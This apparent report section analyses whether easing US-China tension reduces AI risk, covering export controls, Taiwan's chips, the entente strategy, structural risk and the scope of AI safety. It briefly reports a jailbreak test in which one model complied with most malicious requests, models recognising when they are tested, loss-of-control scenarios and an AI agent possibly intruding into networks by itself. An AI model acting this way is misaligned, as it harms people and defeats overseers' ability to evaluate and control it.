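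The United States and China can work on inspection methods before they agree to limit anything. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. American and Soviet scientists tested an inspection method in July 1989, when they took radiation detectors aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to find out whether they could identify a nuclear warhead on a missile. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar test in an ordinary data centre, with one team hiding a training run and the other trying to find it.

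## Could putting peace first increase the danger from AI?

Reducing tension between states could make AI more dangerous in several ways. Peace itself could speed up AI by keeping trade and chip supplies flowing, or prevent a disaster that would have pushed governments to cooperate, so these two risks apply to any successful effort. The other risks depend mainly on the method. Slow methods could draw people into work that produces results too late, concessions that give away a lead in AI could weaken the restraints on a dangerous rival, and a peace imposed by one power could leave that country dominating all the others.

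### Would the benefits come too late?

Rebuilding trust can take decades, while some developers expect extremely powerful AI very soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that another year or two of current trends will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) forecasts the arrival by 2028 of AI that transforms economies and the balance of power. If these forecasts are right, social repair will probably come too late to matter, and an alignment researcher who switches to it gives up work that could still help.

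The danger from AI wouldn't end when the first powerful system arrived. Governments would still have to decide how to use it, whether to build a stronger one, and whether to attack a rival that was about to get one, so a peace programme that took effect later could still help. If it were useless by then, and there were a 70% chance that powerful AI would arrive first, the programme would have to do more than three times as much good as work that takes effect immediately to be equally worthwhile. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive may also be wrong, and any slowdown in AI development would give the programme more time to succeed.

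Laws on AI face the same problem. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act and worries that current policies are at least a year behind the technology. He concludes that legislators should hurry rather than give up.

Diplomacy can sometimes be quick. Trump and Xi agreed on the importance of AI safety measures when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The official talks and the agreement on an incident channel came only four months later, although the channel's details were still unsettled in November. The timing objection is a good reason to prefer quick diplomatic measures to programmes that take a generation, but it doesn't show that reducing tension is a mistake.

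### Would peace speed up AI?

Peace could speed up AI by giving developers larger markets, more investors and easier access to foreign researchers and equipment. But hostility also speeds up technology by giving governments a reason to fund it. NASA's share of American federal spending peaked at more than 4% in 1966, during the race to the Moon, and had fallen to about 1% by the mid-1970s. Better relations with Moscow were only part of the reason, since the United States had already reached the Moon and was paying for a war in Vietnam. AI also has far more paying customers than Moon landings did, so private investment would probably keep AI advancing quickly even if governments lost interest.

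Unrestricted chip sales would help Chinese developers, but they might not speed up AI worldwide by much at first. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best AI chips, was running its advanced production lines at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. While supply is that tight, most chips sold to Chinese customers would otherwise have gone to other customers. Over several years, revenue from a larger market would pay for more factories and increase the total supply of chips.

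Permission to sell chips to China doesn't guarantee that they arrive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covers licences American officials granted between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China under licence in the third quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

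A war over Taiwan would slow AI much more reliably. Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Its share is smaller under a wider definition of "advanced". Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports an earlier industry estimate that Taiwan had 68% of the world's capacity for chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, and that its share would fall to 60% in 2027. That generation dates from the mid-2010s, so the 90% figure is more relevant to AI.

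Other suppliers could not fill the gap quickly. Intel and Samsung both started selling chips made with a newer, 2-nanometre process in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but those were processors for laptops and phones. The United States aims to meet 40% of its need for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of Trump's term, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new American factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

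A war would therefore stop most of the growth in computing power without removing what already exists. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and plans to add another 100,000 next year, 90% of them from Taiwan. If a war cut off the Taiwanese supply, the company would end the year with about 110,000 chips instead of 200,000. Its researchers could still train models on those chips and look for better methods.

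The war would also hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. The American lead in AI depends on chips made in Taiwan, while China is preparing to manage without them. Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, for their advanced chips. Losing Taiwan's chips could therefore shrink the American lead while the two countries were at war, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

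### What a wartime slowdown would look like

A government at war would probably take control of AI development. Chips would be scarce and militarily valuable, so officials would decide who received them. The United States took similar control of factories in the Second World War, and stopped them from making civilian cars in February 1942. A government that controlled the supply of chips could tell AI companies what to build, merge them or take them over.

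Secrecy would also increase. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. A wartime AI project would have similar reasons to shut out independent evaluators and foreign scientists, and to stop publishing safety research. Outsiders would have more trouble learning about failures, and rivals would have to guess how far ahead the project was.

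Nationalisation could make AI safer in some respects. A single project would end commercial competition within the country and might protect its models better against theft. A government could use its control of the project to slow development in peacetime, but during a war it would more likely use it to go faster with the chips it had. The project might also outlast the threat that justified it. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

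Peace would keep the supply of chips flowing, so any method of reducing tension has this drawback. But governments could offset it. The United States and China could agree to limit computing power, and they are far more likely to do so at peace. A war would slow AI only until new factories were built, and it would leave the survivors with less reason to be careful.

### Does cooperation need a disaster?

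Some of the most ambitious attempts at international cooperation came after catastrophes. Governments created the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. If governments cooperate seriously only after a catastrophe, preventing wars might also prevent the agreements needed to govern AI.

This argument relies on a selective list of examples. The Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 killed hundreds of thousands of people and ended in a ceasefire, but it produced no new institution to prevent another war. After COVID-19 killed millions, states took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. By the time they adopted it in May 2025, the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War, but it failed to prevent the even deadlier Second World War.

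The list also leaves out cooperation that happened without a catastrophe. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to keep military bases and weapons tests out of Antarctica. The two superpowers later worked together to eradicate smallpox. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole in it. The Cuban missile crisis produced agreements even though it did not lead to war.

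Even the United Nations is a weaker example than it seems. The Allies were already fighting together when they began planning it, and they signed its charter in June 1945, about six weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima. A year later, the Baruch Plan for shared control of the atomic bomb failed, even though the United States and the Soviet Union had just lived through the deadliest war in history and seen the bomb destroy two cities.

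In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a different explanation for postwar institutions. The winner of a major war is strong enough to design a new order, and may accept limits on its own power so that weaker states will support it. On this view, the institutions depend more on who wins and what they want than on how much people have suffered. A war between the United States and China might have no clear winner, or the winner might not want to limit its own power.

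Relying on a disaster to bring about a global agreement would also be extremely dangerous. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, as Ord estimates, and an agreement would halve it. A disaster that made the agreement 20 percentage points more likely would then lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. If the disaster had more than a 1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, it would add more risk than it removed. This calculation also leaves out the people the disaster would kill, and the Second World War killed more than 60 million.

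People can prepare for a shock without hoping for one. They can draft agreements and test inspection methods now, so that governments have something to adopt if an accident suddenly makes them willing to act. Sometimes a convincing demonstration may be enough to persuade them, without an accident. Amodei argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, helped make policymakers unusually open to action in 2026.

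### The case for a coalition of democracies

Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies should work together to stay ahead in AI. His essay that year, *Machines of Loving Grace*, called this an "entente" strategy. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny its rivals the equipment to do the same. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

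His June 2026 essay describes the coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and refuse to use AI for mass repression. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

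The case depends on how much power a lead in AI would give a country. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. An authoritarian government with such a lead could dominate its neighbours and use AI to watch and control its own people.

Anthropic adds that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because American companies would feel more pressure to skip tests if Chinese developers were close behind, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that China would be more willing to negotiate about safety if it were in a weaker position. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government test, which used a common trick to get around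 models' safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

These figures support the claim that a less cautious rival would be a worse leader. They are weaker evidence on whether a lead makes the leader careful. American companies can already slow down by as much as their lead allows, but the clearest case of one doing so is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November. In a letter that month, US senators cited estimates that China was six to nine months behind, so six weeks is less than a quarter of even the shortest estimated lead.

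### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (Tegmark, 2024). Tegmark argues that if the West tries to win, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because he thinks researchers are closer to building AI as capable as humans than to knowing how to control it, so the AI would end up in charge whichever country finished first.

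Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes such as designing medicines, as fast as they like. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to show quantitatively that the risk was acceptably low before releasing human-level AI or even developing a potentially uncontrollable system. Tegmark expects the United States and China to set these standards out of self-interest, and only then to coordinate them and press other countries to adopt them.

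This plan requires little trust at first, but leaders must share Tegmark's view of the danger. A government has no reason to build human-level AI if it is sure that nobody can control it. But if it sees a good chance of control and a huge prize for the winner, it may still want to race, and will worry that its rival is racing in secret.

Amodei and Tegmark therefore disagree less about China than about how likely developers are to keep control of AI. Both think humans could lose control. If that will happen whoever builds the system, a lead has no value, but if developers are likely to keep control, it matters a great deal which government they answer to. One reader of Tegmark's essay pointed out a related disagreement over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

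Amodei has moved partway towards Tegmark's position. The 2024 strategy included "scaling quickly", but in September 2026 he asked developers to slow down. He still opposes slowing by more than the coalition's lead over China, so the coalition would have to keep racing whenever that lead was short.

Other critics question the motives and assumptions behind the strategy. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Amodei's proposals cannot be fully separated from Anthropic's commercial interests. Current Affairs, an American magazine, objects to simply dividing countries into good democracies and bad autocracies. The objection has some force, because a government can repress its own citizens without threatening other countries. But a powerful new technology could change what an authoritarian government wants to do abroad.

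The coalition would probably increase tension, even if its members didn't intend it to. Amodei wants the coalition to make staying outside less and less attractive, and members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to accept that condition, so it would probably see the coalition as an attempt to weaken the party.

### Do export controls buy time or feed the race?

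American controls on chip exports are the part of this strategy that already exists. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic believes tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which is three to 18 months longer than the senators' estimate. The extra time would make AI safer only if American developers used it for safety work instead of trying to extend their lead.

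Controls can also intensify the race by signalling to the Chinese government that the United States intends to keep it behind, which gives it a reason to spend more on its own chips. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls, and that there is little evidence it is catching up. That weakens the claim that the controls caused China's efforts, but the controls may still have made those efforts more urgent. Chinese developers have also kept up better than the gap in chips would suggest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they appeared to narrow the gap with American developers after May 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI unsettled Washington in July with its Kimi K3 model.

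The November limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are a good example of the friction. They took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), a data centre, or a linked group of them, needs special approval to exceed the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Beijing called the limits "economic coercion". Analysts told CNA, for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that they would test a fragile détente.

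During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 onwards, and the restrictions were still in force when Nixon signed the SALT I nuclear arms agreements. Rivals can evidently negotiate about their most dangerous weapons while one of them withholds technology from the other. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar position on AI in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He supports export controls but rejects aggressively hostile rhetoric about China.

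Better relations could make chip export controls harder to keep. American officials began approving the export of 879,000 chips to China within weeks of a meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Anyone who thinks the controls are essential has good reason to oppose trading them for goodwill, but that isn't a reason to oppose a hotline, talks about accidents or clearer rules for ships near Taiwan, since none of these would give China any chips.

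### Peace under one dominant power

One country could also end the threat of war by becoming too strong for anyone to fight. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its monopoly on atomic bombs to press the Soviet Union into accepting an international authority, threatening war if necessary. A large enough lead in AI might give a country a similar opportunity. With no rival to fear, it could stop racing and take as long as it needed to make AI safe.

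Gaining a decisive lead would be dangerous, because rivals would have a reason to attack first. The result could also be hard to undo. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI could do much of their work without ever refusing. If it kept one government in power permanently, humanity could lose its prospects without a war, and that loss would count as an existential catastrophe.

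Ord attributes 1.7 percentage points of existential risk to great power war. If one country's dominance removed that risk but carried a 3% chance of permanent tyranny, total risk would rise. The chance of tyranny would have to be below 1.7% for total risk to fall.

Having a democracy in charge would reduce this danger but not remove it. Amodei warns that even a democratic government could use automated weapons and surveillance to seize power, and suggests that courts or a legal panel should be able to switch such weapons off. Foreign rivals also limit what a government can do, and a dominant power would have no such rivals. V-Dem researchers find that democracy has recently declined sharply in the United States, which suggests that a democracy could win an AI race and then become less democratic.

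Peace can take other forms. In 1951 Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but a war between them is now almost unimaginable, even though neither rules the other. American protection helped make that possible, so the balance of power still mattered. But the two countries also put their coal and steel industries under shared rules, which let each see what the other was doing with the materials of war.

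## Do peace and trust belong in the field of AI safety?

Peace could make AI safer, but promoting it may still not be a suitable job for people who work on AI safety. Good harvests make some wars less likely, for example, but that doesn't mean alignment researchers should work on agriculture.

People who think AI safety should not include work on peace and trust usually make several objections at once. They say that a field covering every cause of danger would have no boundary. They doubt that machine learning researchers would be good at diplomacy, and point out that foreign ministries, the UN and peace institutes already do this work. They fear that the field would lose credibility with half its audience if it took political positions, and that nobody could tell whether the work had succeeded.

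Part of the dispute is about what "AI safety" means. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* calls it a "boundary object", a term that different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. An AI model could meet the standard in SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm, and still fail the White House's older principles for safe and effective systems, or vice versa. This vagueness helps people cooperate, but a funder choosing between two grants needs a clearer definition.

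### Harm that comes from incentives

Researchers often divide AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division leaves out structural risk, meaning harm that arises from the incentives and circumstances in which people build and use a technology. Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. On one well-known account, European armies relied on train timetables so tightly linked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as planned and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still argue about how much they mattered.

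Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

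Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, it makes more sense to change the incentives everyone faces. They compare this to asking why a mountain slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche.

By this reasoning, rivalry between states belongs in the study of AI risk. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer that he expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Engineers can't remove that reason for adopting the weapons by making them more reliable.

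It doesn't follow that every effort to make peace is AI safety work. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than a category with its own share of the total. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes, but the engineers also made a bad decision. So one can't argue that peace work deserves half the money because structural risk makes up half of all AI risk. It is more useful to ask how much a particular change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

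Zwetsloot and Dafoe's recommendations are modest. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists working on AI policy, because social scientists and historians study how wars and other disasters happen without anyone wanting them. They also wanted more work on norms and institutions for AI, and cited two past successes, the 1972 limits on missile defences and the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Each dealt with one kind of technology and did not address the parties' other disputes.

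### Technical work in a competitive world

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe 29 directions for technical research that might help humanity survive AI. They are most concerned about a misaligned system whose effects humanity could not stop. They also list four "hazardous social conditions" that make this outcome more likely: unsafe races between developers, an economy that no longer needs people, the decline of human abilities through dependence on AI, and poor discussion of the danger.

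Critch and Krueger's leading technical agenda includes rivalry and failing communication among the causes of catastrophe. But they don't ask AI researchers to deal with all of these causes. Their 29 research directions are all technical, and none is for improving public discussion, for which they suggest social science instead. They also leave out the risk that AI might help people invent new weapons.

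They warn that technical progress can make social conditions worse. If researchers learned to make an AI system serve one user reliably, companies could soon supply such systems to millions of users with conflicting aims, before anyone understood how the systems would interact. Competing developers might also become more willing to release powerful systems.

Krueger calls a similar problem the "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. A somewhat better aligned one is useful enough to sell before anyone can trust it. Krueger imagines a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. But the developer's own chance of dying is only one in a million, which many people would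 accept for much less money.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Critch argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who gets it and how they use it. For example, an obedient AI will help its user build a dangerous one if asked. Tools for understanding how a model works also help developers build the next model faster.

The history of ChatGPT gives this argument some support. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, traces how this method contributed to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Code from a project that let models search the web also contributed to ChatGPT. The project's leader had justified it partly as a way to make models more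 honest. But Paul Christiano, one of the alignment researchers, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

One reader of *Safety isn't safety without a social model* objected that research on making AI obedient can be worth doing even if researchers don't worry about who will use it. If AI is much more likely to destroy the world because nobody can specify its goals properly than because it obeys the wrong people, better obedience helps on average. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on how likely the wrong people are to control AI and how much harm they would do, which are judgements about society.

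Critch asks technical researchers to think about how people will use their work. That takes some knowledge of politics, but it doesn't require researchers to work on peace themselves. Critch also warns that people build large alliances by blurring terms such as "alignment" and "existential safety". Calling every contribution to peace "AI safety" would blur such terms further.

### What the field includes in practice

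The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing the field has to an official account. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The chapter on risks covers malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. The part on systemic risks has only two sections, on jobs and human autonomy. War, international tension and trust in government have no sections of their own.

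The field's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most capable systems and leaves broader concerns to others, including a UN scientific panel. The writers can't have overlooked the arguments about conflict and trust, because Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on great power conflict, was one of the two lead writers, and Elizabeth Seger, who works on epistemic security, was in the writing group.

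Bengio and colleagues do say that rivalry makes AI risks harder to manage. They also give a section to "societal resilience", society's ability to withstand and recover from harm involving AI. Their examples include media literacy lessons, offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, none of which changes an AI system. If stockpiling vaccines can count as managing AI risk, critics can't exclude peace work merely because it isn't technical.

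Grey and Segerie divide the subject in a similar way in their textbook chapter. They treat races and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make misuse, misalignment and systemic risks more likely and more severe.

Some funders define their subject more broadly. AI2050 is a five-year, $125 million programme funded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems it wants researchers to solve, which include geopolitical disruption and governance as well as alignment. But the geopolitical category is for disruption that AI causes, so it would easily include a study of how AI might weaken nuclear deterrence but might not include a general effort to calm relations between states so that they develop AI more carefully. AI2050 also aims to make AI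 benefit society in every way by 2050, so its categories don't show what its founders would count as safety.

The UK AI Security Institute has made smaller grants, worth up to £200,000 each and £4 million in total, for protecting social systems from AI. This is further evidence that AI safety funding can pay for non-technical work, though all of this work concerns harm from AI.

### Priorities in countries that face conflict

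Rich countries have done most to define AI safety, and governments elsewhere may see it differently. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) studies what African governments say about AI and distinguishes "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate safety concerns harm from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime, which a government can partly control through its own laws. Structural safety concerns longer-term dangers that take international cooperation to address, such as a few states or companies gaining too much power, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems with harmful goals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would normally class the last of these, misaligned AI, as an accident risk.

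Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and public statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised economic development. The researchers rated attention to safety as low in six of the 13 national strategies and high in only two, those of Nigeria and Morocco. When governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant proximate safety. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of what governments say about AI, which may differ from what governments do.

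One possible explanation is that AI safety is a luxury for governments that still struggle to provide health care and electricity. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this explains part of the pattern, but reply that some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. In a case like this, the same work can serve both peace and AI safety. A team that exposed fake recordings before a tense election would limit a harm from AI and might prevent violence, and it would need people who understood both the technology and the local rumours.

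The sample includes nothing from Sudan, Somalia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so it can't show how governments in the middle of Africa's worst wars think about AI. The most relevant country it includes is Ethiopia, where a civil war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 may have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Yet in 2026 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan rated Ethiopia's strategy medium to high on safety but its speeches low. Recent experience of war evidently doesn't make a government put the dangers of AI first.

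Wars are worth ending for the sake of the people living through them, and treating peace as a branch of AI safety could draw attention away from those people. A funder who ranked conflicts by their effect on AI would put the dispute over Taiwan, where nobody is fighting, far above the war in Sudan. That ranking may be right for someone trying to reduce AI risk, but it would be a bad guide for a peace foundation.

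### Where other fields drew the line

Engineers in other dangerous industries already consider more than the machine. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the tradition of system safety, which owes much to the American engineer Nancy Leveson. Its followers look for safety measures in the equipment, the people who use or depend on it, and the institutions around it. They would treat the career pressures at Uber as part of the hazard.

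Even so, safety engineers don't try to control everything that could make a machine dangerous. American regulations don't require a nuclear power station to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending the country is the armed forces' job. The International Atomic Energy Agency has one department for the safety and security of nuclear plants and another for checking that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

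The war in Ukraine tested this division of labour. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. The IAEA stationed experts at the plant and asked both sides not to fire at it or from it, but didn't try to settle the war. In October 2025 it arranged local ceasefires so that engineers could repair power lines the plant relied on to cool its fuel. Nuclear safety specialists were doing peace work, but only in a small area, for a short time, and on a problem they understood better than most diplomats.

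Doctors have argued about the limits of their field since at least 1848, when the Prussian government sent Rudolf Virchow to investigate a typhus epidemic in Upper Silesia. Virchow blamed poverty and bad government, and recommended democracy, education and fairer taxes. The next year the authorities suspended him from his hospital post because of his politics. He later joined Berlin's city council and helped give the city modern sewers. Both his diagnosis and the sewers dealt with social causes of disease, but the sewers blocked a specific route of infection.

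In medicine today, most doctors treat patients, while public health researchers study how housing, income and pollution make people ill. Doctors have occasionally worked to prevent war too. In 1980 American and Soviet physicians founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize five years later. As doctors, they could explain with special authority that hospitals could not treat the casualties of a nuclear war.

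### Skills, credibility and measurement

The doubt about skills is reasonable for most individual AI researchers but less so for the field as a whole, which can hire historians and former diplomats. A bigger worry is whether the field would listen to them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own system for training, funding and publishing, largely separate from academia. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may feel they have no time for writing. People in such a hurry could easily repeat mistakes that diplomats learned to avoid decades ago.

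There is good evidence that scientists can lose credibility by taking sides. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a later experiment by Floyd Zhang, Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, while the trust of Biden supporters hardly changed. Critch and Krueger similarly feared that if opinions about existential risk from AI came to follow party lines, as opinions about climate change do, people would find it harder to discuss the danger sensibly.

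But much peace work isn't partisan. The Biden administration held official talks with China on AI, and Trump agreed to an incident channel, so an American researcher can help design one without siding with either party. Campaigning against a president's foreign policy would be much riskier for the field's reputation.

The objection about measurement is the weakest, because technical safety work has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release don't reliably predict how AI systems behave in use, and that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Nobody can yet give a firm numerical assurance that a system will avoid a particular kind of harm. A rule that excluded everything the field can't measure would also exclude much of alignment research.

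Researchers have one advantage over diplomats in that they can repeat an experiment thousands of times. Diplomats can't rerun a crisis, but they can measure some of what success depends on. For example, they could place test calls on an incident channel and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

### A test for inclusion

These arguments suggest that a project belongs in AI safety if it reduces AI risk in a way its supporters can state, doing it well requires knowledge of AI, and others neglect it.

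The stated route has to be specific enough for a critic to find the weakest step. "Peace makes everything safer" is too vague. This condition isn't enough, because clever people can invent a route for almost anything. *What just happened?* argues that researchers inside AI companies did this when they persuaded themselves that work on more capable models would help safety. Requiring knowledge of AI excludes projects such as general education, which may well reduce the danger but which teachers understand better than AI researchers do.

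Neglect differs from the other conditions because it can change while the project stays the same. If foreign ministries hired hundreds of AI specialists, an incident channel would still concern AI safety, but it would need less outside help. Requiring neglect also excludes some technical research. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions, so a charity might add little by funding more of that work.

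The three projects below show how the test works.

| Project | Is there a clear route to AI risk? | Does it need knowledge of AI? | Do others neglect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel between the United States and China | Yes, a warning could stop an AI failure from starting a war | Yes | Partly |
| Peacekeeping in a civil war | Only a long and uncertain one | Very little | It lacks money, but large institutions do it |
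| Campaign to raise trust in government | Uncertain, and it could increase the risk | No | No |

The incident channel passes, though it comes closest to failing on neglect because both governments are already negotiating over it. By mid-November, however, they had not settled how it would work. AI specialists could help define an incident, decide which technical records would convince the other side that an intrusion was unintended, and run exercises with invented cases. Diplomats would have trouble doing this alone, since they can't easily judge whether an AI agent broke into a network by itself or on someone's orders.

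Peacekeeping fails the test, although the evidence for it is far better than the evidence for a hotline. It may save many lives, but its effect on AI depends on a chain of events that Kempkey and colleagues themselves consider speculative for loss of control. Soldiers and mediators don't need to understand AI to patrol a ceasefire line. The UN's peacekeeping budget is about $2 billion short, but the UK institute's entire £4 million for protecting social systems would cover only about a quarter of 1% of that. A narrower project could pass. For instance, if a ceasefire banned certain autonomous weapons, the monitors would need someone who could tell whether a drone had chosen its own target.

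A general campaign to raise trust in government fails all three conditions. It could raise or lower AI risk, because more trust helps only if the government deserves it. Publicity specialists could run it without knowing anything about AI, and governments already spend plenty on their own image. Helping a regulator publish test results that outsiders can check would be a much better project, because it needs people who understand AI.

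Awkwardly, the test can exclude very important projects. A lasting settlement over Taiwan might reduce AI risk more than any research programme, but it would fail the test because it requires little knowledge of AI and thousands of officials already work on the dispute. Governments should still seek a settlement, and AI risk gives them another reason to do so. The test implies only that an AI safety researcher with a year to spare would probably achieve more by working on the incident channel.
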